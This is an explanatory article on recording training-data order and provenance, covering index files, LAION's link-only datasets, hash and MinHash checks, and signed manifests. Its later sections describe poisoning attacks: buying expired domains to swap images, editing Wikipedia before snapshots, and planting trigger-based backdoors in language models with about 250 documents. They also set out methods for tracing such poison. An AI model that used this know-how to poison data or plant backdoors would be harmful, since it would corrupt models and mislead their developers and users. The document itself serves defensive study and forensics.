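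A list of hash digests for every document takes up about 43 times as much space as the index file, which records only the order of the examples, because a digest is eight times as long as an index number and there are more than five documents for every example. Shortening the digests to 8 bytes would cut the list to 31 gigabytes. Short digests are good enough for a developer's own bookkeeping, since the expected number of accidental matches among 3.87 billion documents is only 0.4. But someone could deliberately create two documents with the same short digest after roughly four billion attempts, so they aren't good enough to settle a dispute.

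To match examples to documents, a reader also needs to know where each document starts. Storing these positions at eight bytes per document takes another 31 gigabytes, ten times the size of the index file. Together, the order, the document positions and the full document digests take about 158 gigabytes, less than 1% of the space the tokens take. A developer that can afford to train on trillions of tokens therefore has little reason to omit these records to save storage.

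The sizes are similar for Ai2's newest models. *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, announces five small models pretrained on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens. If their examples are also 8,192 tokens long, the index files range from about 0.2 to 2.5 gigabytes.

Four-byte numbers can represent about 4.3 billion different values, and OLMo-core stops with an error if a dataset has more examples than that. At 8,192 tokens per example, the limit is about 35 trillion tokens, while at Pythia's 2,048 it would be under 9 trillion. The limit applies to one pass over the data, since each epoch has its own index file. Eight-byte numbers would remove the limit in practice but double the size of the file, which would still be 1/4,096 of the size of the tokens.

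### Why the planned order differs from the consumed order

An index file gives the order of examples planned before the first step, and a run may end before using them all. Ai2 stopped training Olmo 3's larger model at 5.5 trillion tokens, so about 52 million examples at the end of a full-epoch index never reached the model.

After a crash, the run goes back to its last checkpoint, discards the updates made since then, and repeats their batches. As long as the loader restores its position correctly, the updates that produced the final weights still follow the order in the index file.

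Changing the batch size is more confusing because a step number no longer corresponds to a fixed place in the list. OLMo-core permits changes by whole-number factors and keeps its place, so no examples are lost or repeated. Suppose a run uses 512 examples per batch for 1,000 steps and 1,024 after that. Step 1,200 then covers positions 715,776 to 716,799 in the index file, but a reader who assumed 512 throughout would look up positions 613,888 to 614,399. The checkpoint doesn't resolve this, because when the batch size doubles, the loader halves its count of processed batches from 1,000 to 500 and doesn't save when the change happened.

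Overriding a fingerprint mismatch can do the most damage. OLMo-core stops if the fingerprint doesn't match on a restart, but the developer can change a setting to continue anyway. This is harmless if someone has only renamed a file. If someone has removed a file, the list has a different length, so the same seed produces a new shuffle, and the loader continues from its old position in that new shuffle.

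At step 500,000 of the Olmo 3 7B run, the model would have seen 256 million examples, or 35% of the total. If a small file disappeared at that point, about 35% of the remaining 468 million places would go to examples the model had already seen. By the end, it would have trained on about 165 million examples twice and missed about as many. Reconstructing the order of the examples would take both index files and the step at which one replaced the other. OLMo-core's second loader, which combines separate data sources, is stricter. *Source code for olmo_core.data.composable.data_loader* shows that it keeps a fingerprint for each source and has no override, though a developer can append new sources if the run hasn't yet gone through the existing ones.

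OLMo-core has an optional filter for repetitive text, which flags any example where a sequence of 1 to 13 tokens occurs at least 32 times in a row, such as a long line of dashes. The loader keeps a flagged example in the batch, but the training program sets its loss to zero, so the model learns nothing from it. The index file lists it like any other example. Anyone with the tokens and the filter's settings can identify the flagged examples, but only if the developer recorded that the filter was on.

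Engineers may also skip data on purpose. Google's 2022 paper on PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, reports that the loss jumped about twenty times during training. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the jump and skipped roughly 200 to 500 batches, and the jump did not recur. Training on the same batches from a different checkpoint produced no jump, so the data alone did not cause it. After a skip of 300 batches, every step uses the batch planned for 300 steps later, so a reader who doesn't know about the skip will look up the wrong examples for the rest of the run.

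A finished model may have more than one data order. Ai2's *OLMo* lists three runs with different seeds for the second training stage of the 7-billion-parameter model in OLMo 2, an earlier family. Ai2 then averaged the weights from these runs. It also merged two parallel runs from the middle stage of Olmo 3 32B. For such a model, "step 3,000 of stage 2" refers to several batches, so a complete record must include the order of every merged run.

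### What a log written during the run adds

A log written as the training program consumes each batch can settle these questions. It takes little extra work because OLMo-core already attaches a number to each example it passes to the training program, which only has to save those numbers. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter model trained at 1,960 tokens per second per processor. At that speed, 1,024 processors finish a batch in about 4.2 seconds, and the example numbers for each batch take up 4 kilobytes.

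A developer who keeps the index file can store even less, such as one 32-byte digest of the tokens in each batch. For the 1.4 million steps of the 7-billion-parameter run, the digests would take up 45 megabytes. Like the batch digests suggested for Pythia, they would expose a faulty reconstruction, but they would also reveal skipped batches, a changed batch size or a new shuffle. Because each digest covers the tokens themselves, it would also catch a file whose contents changed but whose size did not, which the fingerprint misses.

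The log also needs to record which checkpoint each restart used, whether the program applied the update, and which examples the filter masked, because batch digests don't contain this information. It should cover any other source of randomness too. Oba and colleagues train models to recover text from random noise, but their published checkpoints don't include the state of the generator that produced the noise. A resumed run therefore gets the right examples in the right order but with different noise, so its weights will not match the original's.

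Oba and colleagues checked their planned order against what training read. Their software can list the documents behind any step, and one of its tests retokenises those documents and compares the result with the tokens the loader delivered. All the tests passed on a small build of a billion tokens. For the released data, the team traced 170 training examples from eight points in the order, covering all six sources, and every token matched. This is good evidence that the mapping from steps to documents is correct. However, 2 trillion tokens make up almost a billion examples of 2,048 tokens each, so checking eight points could easily miss a stretch where the run departed from the plan. A digest for every step would let a reader check any part of the run.

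## LAION and datasets kept as links and hashes

EleutherAI and Ai2 publish the tokenised text that their models trained on, so anyone rebuilding a batch can start from the right bytes. Developers who train on images often have no such files. LAION, a non-profit research organisation, built some of the largest open collections of captioned images, and the image generator Stable Diffusion trained on parts of one of them. LAION publishes only the captions and the web addresses of the images. Developers have to download the images from the websites that host them, which can change or remove an image at any time.

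### What LAION published

*LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes how LAION built its first large collection, LAION-400M. Volunteers' computers searched Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, for images with a written description in the page's code. The computers downloaded each image and used CLIP, an OpenAI model that compares images with text, to score how well the image matched its description. LAION dropped poor matches, very short descriptions and very small files, and kept 413 million image-text pairs.

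The public list takes up 50 gigabytes. Each row gives an image's address, caption and dimensions, its CLIP score, any licence LAION found, and an estimate of whether the image is sexually explicit. LAION also made a 10-terabyte version with the images, shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels, but kept it for internal use because of licensing. Other people own the copyright in the images, and a list of addresses avoids redistributing them. LAION's *Questions, answered* describes the datasets as "simply indexes to the internet".

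Most people download the images with img2dataset, a free program that can fetch 100 million of them in 20 hours on one machine. At that speed, LAION-400M takes about three and a half days. Two developers who download from the same list a year apart end up with different images. An order log that records examples by their row in LAION's list therefore identifies only their addresses, and the image found at each address depends on the day of the download.

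### Buying part of a dataset for $60

A web address depends on a domain name, which its owner must keep renewing. If the owner doesn't, anyone can buy the domain and put a new image at the old address. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the curators saw one image and later downloaders receive another. The attacker can't change the captions, but the public list shows which domain hosts the image for each caption, so an attacker can buy the domains whose captions suit the attack.

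To estimate the cost, the researchers looked up every domain in May and August 2022, from two data centres each time, and counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. Expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M. The researchers then ranked the domains for sale by images per dollar. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. The same sum would have bought control of the same share of COYO-700M, a similar collection. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because collecting it took almost a year and some of the earliest domains had already expired.

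An attacker may need far fewer than 41,000 images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, choosing captions from domains that cost $1,000 in total, and trained a CLIP-style model on the result. In 60% of their attempts, the model classified a chosen image as the attacker intended. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as explicit worked more than 90% of the time.

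The attack affects only people who download the images after the attacker has bought the domains. To find out how often people still download the collections, the researchers bought six expired domains from each one and logged the requests, answering each with a "not found" error. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90% of the links they controlled. By this strict measure, people downloaded LAION-400M at least ten times a month, and the researchers could have poisoned over 800 downloads across the collections in six months. They found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack.

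### What a hash check costs

As a remedy, Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a SHA-256 hash of each image file alongside its address. The downloader hashes each file it receives and discards any that doesn't match. For LAION-400M, the hashes would add about 13 gigabytes to the 50-gigabyte list. Six collections adopted the proposal, including LAION-400M and the three parts of its successor, LAION-5B. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset.

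Published hashes help only if someone checks them. Two older collections of face photographs had hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each collection checked them. LAION-5B had also come with hashes, but these covered the text of the URL and caption, so they would not have changed if someone had replaced the image.

An exact hash also rejects harmless changes, such as when a website resizes an image or compresses it again to save space. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect on Conceptual Captions, a Google collection for which they had the original files from 2018. By 2023, the 3.3 million images had fared as follows:

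| Result in 2023 | Images | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| No longer online | 0.4 million | 12% |
| Online, but the file had changed | 1.8 million | 55% |
| Online and identical | 1.1 million | 33% |

A developer who checked the hashes would have discarded 62% of the images still online, almost all of them probably harmless. Among domains hosting more than ten images in the same collection, the researchers found three that had changed both their images and their registration. Two still belonged to their original owners, and the third showed advertisements. Curators could therefore reduce the number of harmless images discarded by downloading the images again from time to time, accepting altered files from domains whose owners have not changed, and publishing new hashes for them. This check would not catch an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain.

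Dead links are a separate loss, and hashes can't bring the images back. *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023) examines methods for telling which images Stable Diffusion was trained on. It reports that about 10% of the LAION-5B links tried were dead. The images behind the other links might have changed, so the paper's test set could include some that Stable Diffusion was never trained on.

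The losses are not quite random. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) compared samples of 1,000 images from DataComp, another collection published as links. The images that failed to download were slightly larger, contained more faces and matched their captions better than those that downloaded. Developers' own filters remove more images after the download. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) found that, in a later crawl of DataComp, the most common reason for rejecting a downloaded image was that its shorter side was under 256 pixels.

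Some developers replace the missing images, which makes their copies diverge further. *Theia* (2026) describes a downloader for Incidents1M, a collection of photographs of disasters and accidents. When a link fails permanently, the program replaces it with one of the remaining 1.7 million, so the final selection depends on which websites were working that day. The program rejects incomplete files and error pages saved as images, but it would accept a complete image from a domain's new owner.

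For these reasons, a developer who trains on a links-only collection needs a manifest of the files it actually received. If the developer's software resizes the images, as img2dataset does by default in LAION's workflow, the manifest should contain a hash of each file before and after resizing. The developer can compare the first hash with the curators' hash and use the second to identify the file used in training.

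Hashes also can't detect changes made to a file before the curators hashed it. LAION assembled LAION-5B in 2022 but didn't hash the images until early 2023. If an attacker had replaced an image between those dates, LAION would have published the hash of the replacement, and the replacement would have passed every later check.

Poison that is already on a page when a crawler arrives causes the same problem. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, and anyone who can post in one can put text into a future dataset. Carlini and colleagues describe a related attack on Wikipedia, which publishes full copies of its articles twice a month. Its software copies the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit each one just before it is copied. The published copy keeps the change even if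 an editor soon reverses it. The researchers estimated from past edits that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. Hashing the finished copy would not help, but it would help to copy the articles in random order or wait a day for editors to make corrections.

### Finding images that nobody may look at

LAION's hashes had a second use after December 2023, when Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that LAION-5B included links to hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the collection and then had to find the links without collecting the images, which are illegal to possess. According to the AI Incident Database, most American research institutions may not view such material to verify a finding, so Thiel's team relied on automated matching and on confirmation from the Canadian Centre for Child Protection.

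Child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes of abuse images that they have already identified. LAION compared these lists with the hashes it had computed in early 2023 as a defence against poisoning. Without those hashes, it would have had to download the images again. The comparison also covered images that had since disappeared from the web. LAION (2024) gives these results:

| Source of the hashes | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
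|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
| David Thiel | 3,114 | 1,714 |
| All three, counting each link once | | 2,236 |

LAION removed all 2,236 links and released the cleaned collection, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, with about 5.5 billion links. Anyone with the old list could compare it with the new one to find the removed links, which might have given them a directory of illegal images. To prevent this, LAION also removed about 65 million other links that its filters rated as likely to be explicit and whose captions contained suspicious words, so only about one in 29,000 of the removed links had matched a known abuse image. People with the old collection can therefore use the new list to clean their copies without learning which links were illegal.

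LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, because many of the links were probably dead. But the figure could also be too low, because nearly all the matches came from exact image hashes, which miss copies that a website has resized or recompressed. The figures for Conceptual Captions show how common such changes are. Exact matching also misses abuse images that no organisation has identified yet.

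Perceptual hashing deals with altered copies. A perceptual hash describes roughly what an image looks like, so similar images get similar hashes. A simple version shrinks the image to a coarse grid, measures the brightness of each square, and writes 1 for squares brighter than the average and 0 for the rest. Here is an invented example with nine squares:

```
Original:  200 190 60 | 180 150 50 | 90 40 30   average 110   hash 110110000
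Copy:      204 188 63 | 183 149 52 | 92 41 28   average 111   hash 110110000
```

Compression has changed all nine values, so the exact hashes of the two files would be unrelated, but the perceptual hashes are identical. Practical systems use longer hashes and accept a match if only a few digits differ. Thiel used PhotoDNA, Microsoft's perceptual hashing system for known abuse images, along with exact hashes, a search for similar images, and classifiers that could detect possible new cases.

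The same tolerance makes perceptual hashes a poor defence against poisoning. An attacker can adjust a harmful image until its perceptual hash matches that of the image it replaces. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but Carlini and colleagues still count it as vulnerable. An exact hash is safer for deciding which downloaded images to accept, because a false match there means accepting the attacker's image. False matches matter less to curators looking for images to remove, who lose only one harmless picture each time.

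The choice of exact hash matters too. LAION matched images using MD5 and SHA-1, and also recommends its MD5 hashes for checking downloads. Researchers have known since 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 hash. An attacker could make one harmless and one harmful file this way, put the harmless one online, and swap in the harmful one after the curators have hashed it. There is no known way to do this with SHA-256.

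### Comparing whole datasets with MinHash

A developer may also want to measure how much two datasets overlap without exchanging the data or the full lists of hashes. MinHash estimates this from a short fingerprint of each dataset. It measures overlap as Jaccard similarity, the number of items the datasets share divided by the number of distinct items across both.

Take one dataset with items a, b, c and d, and another with b, c, d and e. They share three of five different items, so their similarity is 60%. To estimate this with MinHash, each owner runs the same series of hash functions over its items and keeps only the lowest value from each function. The table uses five functions, with small invented numbers in place of real hashes:

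| Function | Values for a, b, c, d, e | Lowest in first dataset | Lowest in second dataset | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 1, 4, 5, 2 | 1 (from b) | 1 (from b) | yes |
| 2 | 1, 4, 2, 3, 5 | 1 (from a) | 2 (from c) | no |
| 3 | 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 1 (from c) | 1 (from c) | yes |
| 4 | 5, 3, 4, 1, 2 | 1 (from d) | 1 (from d) | yes |
| 5 | 2, 3, 5, 4, 1 | 2 (from a) | 1 (from e) | no |

Three of the five values match, which gives an estimate of 60%. The method works because each of the five items is equally likely to get the lowest value overall, and the two datasets share the same lowest value only if that item is in both. The chance of a match is therefore equal to the Jaccard similarity. We chose this example to give an accurate estimate, but estimates from so few functions are often less accurate. For a similarity J and k functions, the standard error is the square root of J × (1 −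 J) / k, so 400 functions give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points when J is 50%.

Trail of Bits' *Datasig*, a tool the security company released in 2025, uses this method with 400 values. If each is a full 20-byte SHA-1 hash, the fingerprint takes up 8 kilobytes, however large the dataset. Trail of Bits tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Datasig estimated the similarity between the full training set and half of it at 52.5% (210 of the 400 values matched), while the true figure is 50%. It estimated 13% for the test set and a merged set that contained all of it, while the true figure is 14.3%. A low score therefore doesn't rule out that one dataset contains all of another.

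Trail of Bits presents Datasig as a way to detect models trained on compromised data. It could show that two developers used largely the same dataset, but it would usually miss the kind of attack Carlini and colleagues describe. If an attacker replaces 0.01% of the images, the similarity between the clean and poisoned versions is about 99.98%, and there is a 92% chance that all 400 values still match.

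Datasig tolerates changes to the list of items, but not to the items themselves, because it starts from an exact hash of each one. The 2018 and 2023 versions of Conceptual Captions together contain about 5.1 million distinct files, of which 1.1 million appear in both, so their similarity is only 22%, although 88% of the links still work.

MinHash can also tolerate small edits if the items are pieces of a document. A 1,000-word page has 998 overlapping runs of three words. Changing one word in the middle replaces three of them, so the two versions share 995 of 1,001 distinct runs, a similarity of 99.4%.

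A fingerprint still reveals something about the data. Anyone who has a public dataset can fingerprint it the same way and estimate how much of it the developer used, at least if it makes up a large part of the developer's data.

### Signed manifests and official guidance

A signed manifest is a list of hashes with a digital signature that shows who vouches for the list. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, offers a model-signing tool that hashes every file in a model's folder and signs the list of hashes. A developer could do the same with a folder of training data.

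The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets standards for recording where media files come from, has published a format that covers datasets. Under C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a developer lists the address and hash of each file, signs the list, and stores it in a separate file if the data format has no room for it. A model's signed record can then refer to the record of its training data, and each checkpoint can refer to the previous one. C2PA also warns that an attacker can poison a model by changing the order of its training data. A developer could guard against this by adding the index file, which holds the shuffled order, to the signed list.

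Signing whole files keeps the manifest small. In Schuhmann's format, LAION-400M fills 41,455 archive files of up to 10,000 images each, so a list of their SHA-256 hashes would take up only 1.3 megabytes. But one missing image changes the hash of the whole archive, so two people who download the images at different times will get different hashes for most archives, even if nearly all their images are identical. A file-level manifest can help protect a developer's own copy, but comparing copies requires a hash for each image.

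Government security agencies now recommend most of these measures. The US National Security Agency issued *AI Data Security* (2025) jointly with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the UK. This non-binding guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It recommends that they sign each dataset when they take it in, using signatures that a quantum computer could not forge, and that anyone who later changes the data sign the new version. It also recommends recording changes in an append-only ledger.

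In their guidance, NSA and its partners name LAION-2B and COYO-700M as vulnerable to split-view poisoning and repeat the $60 estimate. They ask curators to publish a hash of every raw file, and downloaders to discard any file that doesn't match its hash. Applied to Conceptual Captions in 2023, this rule would have removed the 1.8 million altered images. The agencies also ask curators to download the data again periodically and inspect any changes, which could save many of those images if the curators then published new hashes. Inspecting every change by hand is impractical for a collection of billions of links, so curators would need an automated way to choose which changes to inspect closely.

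## Tracing poisoned examples after an attack

Training data can match every published hash and still be harmful. In data poisoning, an attacker puts altered or specially written examples into the training data to change how the model behaves. The attacker might buy expired domains, edit web pages just before a crawler copies them, or work for a contractor that supplies training examples. Many attacks plant a backdoor, a behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase or a yellow sticker on a road sign. Because the model otherwise behaves normally, ordinary tests are likely to miss the backdoor, and the first sign of it may be a report from a user. The developer then has to find the training examples that caused the behaviour, starting from one bad output.

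### How few examples a backdoor needs

Poisoned examples are hard to find because they can be a tiny part of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random positions. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learns the backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers trained 72 models in total, using three random seeds for each setting and half or double the usual amount of data in some runs.

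The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, so the same 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016% of the largest model's. At OPEN-1B's average of 1,356 tokens per document, the largest model's 260 billion tokens would come from about 192 million documents, so an investigator would be looking for about one poisoned document in every 770,000.

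To test the effect of timing, the researchers resumed training Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model from several checkpoints, using a backdoor that makes the model switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not on their share of the data. When a batch contained many poisoned examples, the attack required more of them in total. Souly and colleagues suggest this is because the model's weights must be updated on poisoned data a certain number of separate times. About four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples were enough, whether they came at step 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

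Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model using a smaller set of examples, gave similar results. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the switch to German from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

However, the number of poisoned examples does not determine the success of every attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that the success of a different fine-tuning attack depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the count. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) even found cases where adding clean data makes an attack stronger. They instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that mentioned the name Michael. A second model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other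 users, it answered in German to 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

The proposed explanation is that when every example contains the trigger, the model has no clean examples for contrast and so doesn't learn to connect the behaviour with the trigger in particular. A developer who tested the 5,000 lists separately would therefore have found them harmless, so a useful record has to cover the whole training set, not only the suspicious parts.

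It is also uncertain how many backdoors survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When Souly and colleagues imitated this training on their poisoned Pythia models, the backdoor almost disappeared. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors from one of two poison designs survived it in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, though the poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining data.

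### Working back from one bad output

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for tracing poison in image and malware classifiers. A single poisoned example usually has little effect, so the method looks for groups. It starts with one input that the model misclassified and the wrong label the model gave it, and then clears innocent training examples one group at a time:

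1. For each training example, calculate how the weights in the model's last layer would shift if the model unlearned that example. To unlearn an example means to move towards giving every label the same probability.
2. Split the examples into two clusters, so that examples with similar effects on the weights are together.
3. For each cluster, fine-tune a copy of the model to unlearn that cluster while keeping its answers on the rest of the data.
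4. Give the copy the misclassified input. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong label as the original model was, the cluster does not explain the attack, so discard it.
5. Split the remaining examples again and repeat until there is nothing more to discard. The examples left over are the suspected poison.

The test in step 4 clearly separated poisoned clusters from innocent ones. In one attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images, the original model's average loss on the wrong label was 0.09 (a probability of about 91%). Unlearning an innocent cluster lowered the loss to 0.02 (98%), because poison then made up a larger share of the remaining data. Unlearning a poisoned cluster raised it to 6.91 (0.1%). The method needed about three rounds on average to isolate the poison, and about eleven for a subtler attack on the same collection, in which the poisoned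 images had correct labels and changes too small to see.

Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, using 1,000 misclassified inputs for each. Four of the datasets were image collections, the largest containing 2.6 million photographs of faces. The fifth contained 600,000 software files for training a malware detector. Average precision, the share of flagged examples that were poisoned, was at least 98.4% in every combination. Average recall, the share of poisoned examples that the method flagged, was at least 96.8%. A search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

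Attackers who knew about the method found it hard to evade without weakening their own attack. For example, they could add harmless images designed to fill the gap between the clean and poisoned clusters. In the face collection, 10,000 such images reduced the method's precision from 99.8% to 94.1%, but they also reduced the attack's success rate from 99.8% to 21%.

These results don't show that the method would work on a language model's pretraining data, where poison may be far rarer. In the backdoor attacks on images, 10% of the training data was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the method's precision of 99.5% and recall of 98.9% imply that it wrongly flagged about 25 of 45,000 clean images, or one in 1,800. At the same error rate, a search through 192 million documents would flag about 107,000 clean ones along with the 250 poisoned ones.

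The method also assumes the developer has kept all the training data, because steps 1 and 3 use every example. Tracing the poison to a supplier requires reliable records of where each example came from, which a signed manifest with source labels could provide. Shan and colleagues warn that an attacker could still stage a misclassification that makes an innocent supplier look guilty, so they recommend that a person review the findings before anyone acts on them.

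Clarke and colleagues' findings suggest another weakness. Step 4 assumes that an attack does not depend on clean data, but their backdoor needed both the poisoned lists and the clean ones. Unlearning either group might weaken the backdoor, and the method would then discard neither. If neither group is discarded in the first round, Shan and colleagues take this as a sign that no poisoning took place.

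### Tracing poison in language models

The method does not transfer well to models that write code. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried it on models they had fine-tuned to suggest insecure code, such as a web request that doesn't check a site's security certificate. It missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files. Gao and colleagues attribute the misses to the attackers' disguises, which kept the poisoned files from forming a separate cluster.

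The tool CodeTracer searches for training files with the same unsafe behaviour as the reported output. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 first writes a structured description of what is wrong with the output. A smaller model then compares the bad code with each function in the training files and selects the 500 most similar files. Finally, GPT-4.1 checks each of these for the same unsafe behaviour. The tool needs the text of the training files but not the weights of the poisoned model.

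The fine-tuning data had 80,000 clean Python files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. Across eight attacks on three kinds of code, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. Each search took less than a minute and cost about 33 cents. Removing the flagged files cut the attacks' success rates from between 17% and 89% to 3% or less.

CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files each time, so in every attack with 20 poisoned files, most of the flagged files were clean. These false positives matter little to a developer who only wants to clean the data, since 72 files are less than 0.1% of the set, but they matter much more to one who wants to accuse the people who wrote the flagged files.

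Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compare what happens inside the model rather than the text. Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of numbers called a representation. For each training example, their method saves two lists from one layer. One is the representation of the last token of the prompt, which sums up what the model has read. The other is the gradient at the first token of the answer, which shows how the representation would have to change to make that answer more likely. The method computes the same two lists for the bad output and ranks the training examples by how similar their lists are to those of the output.

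Li and colleagues tested this on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each on about 5,000 examples, of which 250 had a trigger at the start of the prompt and an answer with an altered tone. On average, at least 99.7% of the 250 examples the method ranked highest were poisoned. Six earlier methods, which compare gradients of the weights, reached at most 7.7%, compared with the 5% expected from choosing at random. In a second test, the researchers replaced the backdoor examples with 250 openly harmful ones, and the method's precision was between 96.6% and 99.2%.

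These results are impressive, but all the backdoor examples shared one trigger and one kind of answer, which probably made them easier to group than a careful attacker's would be. The method also produces a ranking with no cutoff, so an investigator who doesn't know that there are 250 poisoned examples has to decide where to stop.

Sometimes the harmful training data looks nothing like the behaviour it causes. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code can lead it to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to trace such advice back to the code. They computed a compressed gradient for each training example, using only the model's last four blocks of layers to save time, and measured how well it matched the gradients of the harmful answers.

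The test set had 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 similar examples of secure code. In a model from the Mistral family, a random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model, this happened only 60.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Scores like these could help identify a suspicious source, but they are too weak to establish that a particular example is poisoned.

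Reddy and colleagues then used the scores to filter Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset with 939,343 examples. Computing the gradients took about an hour on eight graphics processors. They removed the 20% of examples that most resembled unsafe answers, nearly 188,000 in all, and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. The success rate of a standard attack on the models' safety training fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. This is good evidence that the scores contain information about safety, but most of the removed examples may have been harmless. Reddy and colleagues propose using the method to investigate attacks, but they have not tested it on deliberately poisoned data.

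### Narrowing the search by checkpoint

All three of these language-model studies traced behaviour to fine-tuning data, and pretraining data is usually much larger. An order log can reduce how much pretraining data investigators have to search, provided the developer also kept checkpoints. The investigators first find out when the backdoor appeared, before they search the data.

Pythia has a checkpoint every 1,000 steps over a run of 143,000 steps. If the finished model has a backdoor, investigators can load the checkpoint from step 71,000 and enter the trigger. They next test step 107,000 if the model behaves normally, or step 35,000 if it misbehaves. Each test halves the number of intervals in which the backdoor could have appeared, so eight tests are enough to search all 143. The search ends with two neighbouring checkpoints, of which only the later one has the backdoor. Investigators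 can then use the data order log to identify the 1,024,000 examples the model trained on between them, out of 146,432,000 in the whole run.

Searching fewer examples saves computing time and reduces false positives. A method that wrongly flags one in 1,800 clean examples would flag about 81,000 clean examples across the whole run, but only about 570 in this interval. If all 250 poisoned examples were in the interval and the method found them, they would make up about 30% of the flagged examples, compared with 0.3% in a search of the whole run.

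A developer that kept the optimiser state from the earlier checkpoint can also replay the 1,000 steps, using less than 1% of the original run's compute, and save the model after each one. With ten more tests, it could then find the step at which the backdoor first appeared. The poison would probably be in that batch and the few before it, because Pythia needed about four fully poisoned batches to learn the switch to German.

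This search can go wrong if the backdoor fades. If the model learned the backdoor at step 40,000 and had lost it by step 71,000, the investigators would search the wrong half of the run after the first test. Testing every tenth checkpoint first would reduce this risk but require a few more tests.

Some backdoors also can't be detected by testing a pretraining checkpoint directly. For example, an attacker may want the finished assistant to answer harmful requests whenever they include the trigger. Souly and colleagues did not use this kind of backdoor in their pretraining experiments because a pretrained model continues harmful text with or without the trigger until later training teaches it to refuse. Investigators would have to give each checkpoint that later training before testing it.

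### Poison spread through the whole run

The larger problem is that the poison may not have arrived all at once. Data loaders shuffle documents, so poison from the web normally ends up spread across the run, as it was in the main experiments by Souly and colleagues. If 250 poisoned examples were spread evenly over Pythia's 143,000 steps, the model would see one about every 572 steps. The backdoor would appear once it had seen enough of them, and the interval in which it appeared would contain only about two. The table compares this with a case where all the poison arrived together:

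| | All 250 between steps 90,000 and 91,000 | 250 spread evenly over the run |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the interval where the backdoor appears | 1,024,000 | 1,024,000 |
| Poisoned examples among them | up to 250 | about 2 |
| Last checkpoint before any poison | step 90,000 | probably step 512 or earlier |
| Share of the run to repeat | 37% | nearly all |

An abrupt start therefore suggests that the poison came with data the developer added at that point, or that someone interfered with the loader. A gradual start does little to identify the source, because in an evenly shuffled run the model trains on every source at a steady rate, so all of them would fit the backdoor's growth equally well.

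Once investigators have found some poisoned examples by other means, the data order log shows how many times the model trained on each one, and when. Some may never have reached the model. If 250 poisoned documents had been scattered through OPEN-1B's collection, its incomplete pass over the data would have missed about 28 of them.

The log can also connect flagged examples to their sources, if the loader kept labels for its files, as OLMo-core does. If a website supplied 1% of the training data but 40% of the flagged examples, investigators could search everything from that site, including documents the tracing method missed.

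Finally, the developer can use the log to find the last checkpoint before the first known poisoned example, remove the poison and retrain from there. This avoids repeating 63% of the run if the poison first appeared at step 90,000, but saves almost nothing if it was spread evenly through the run.

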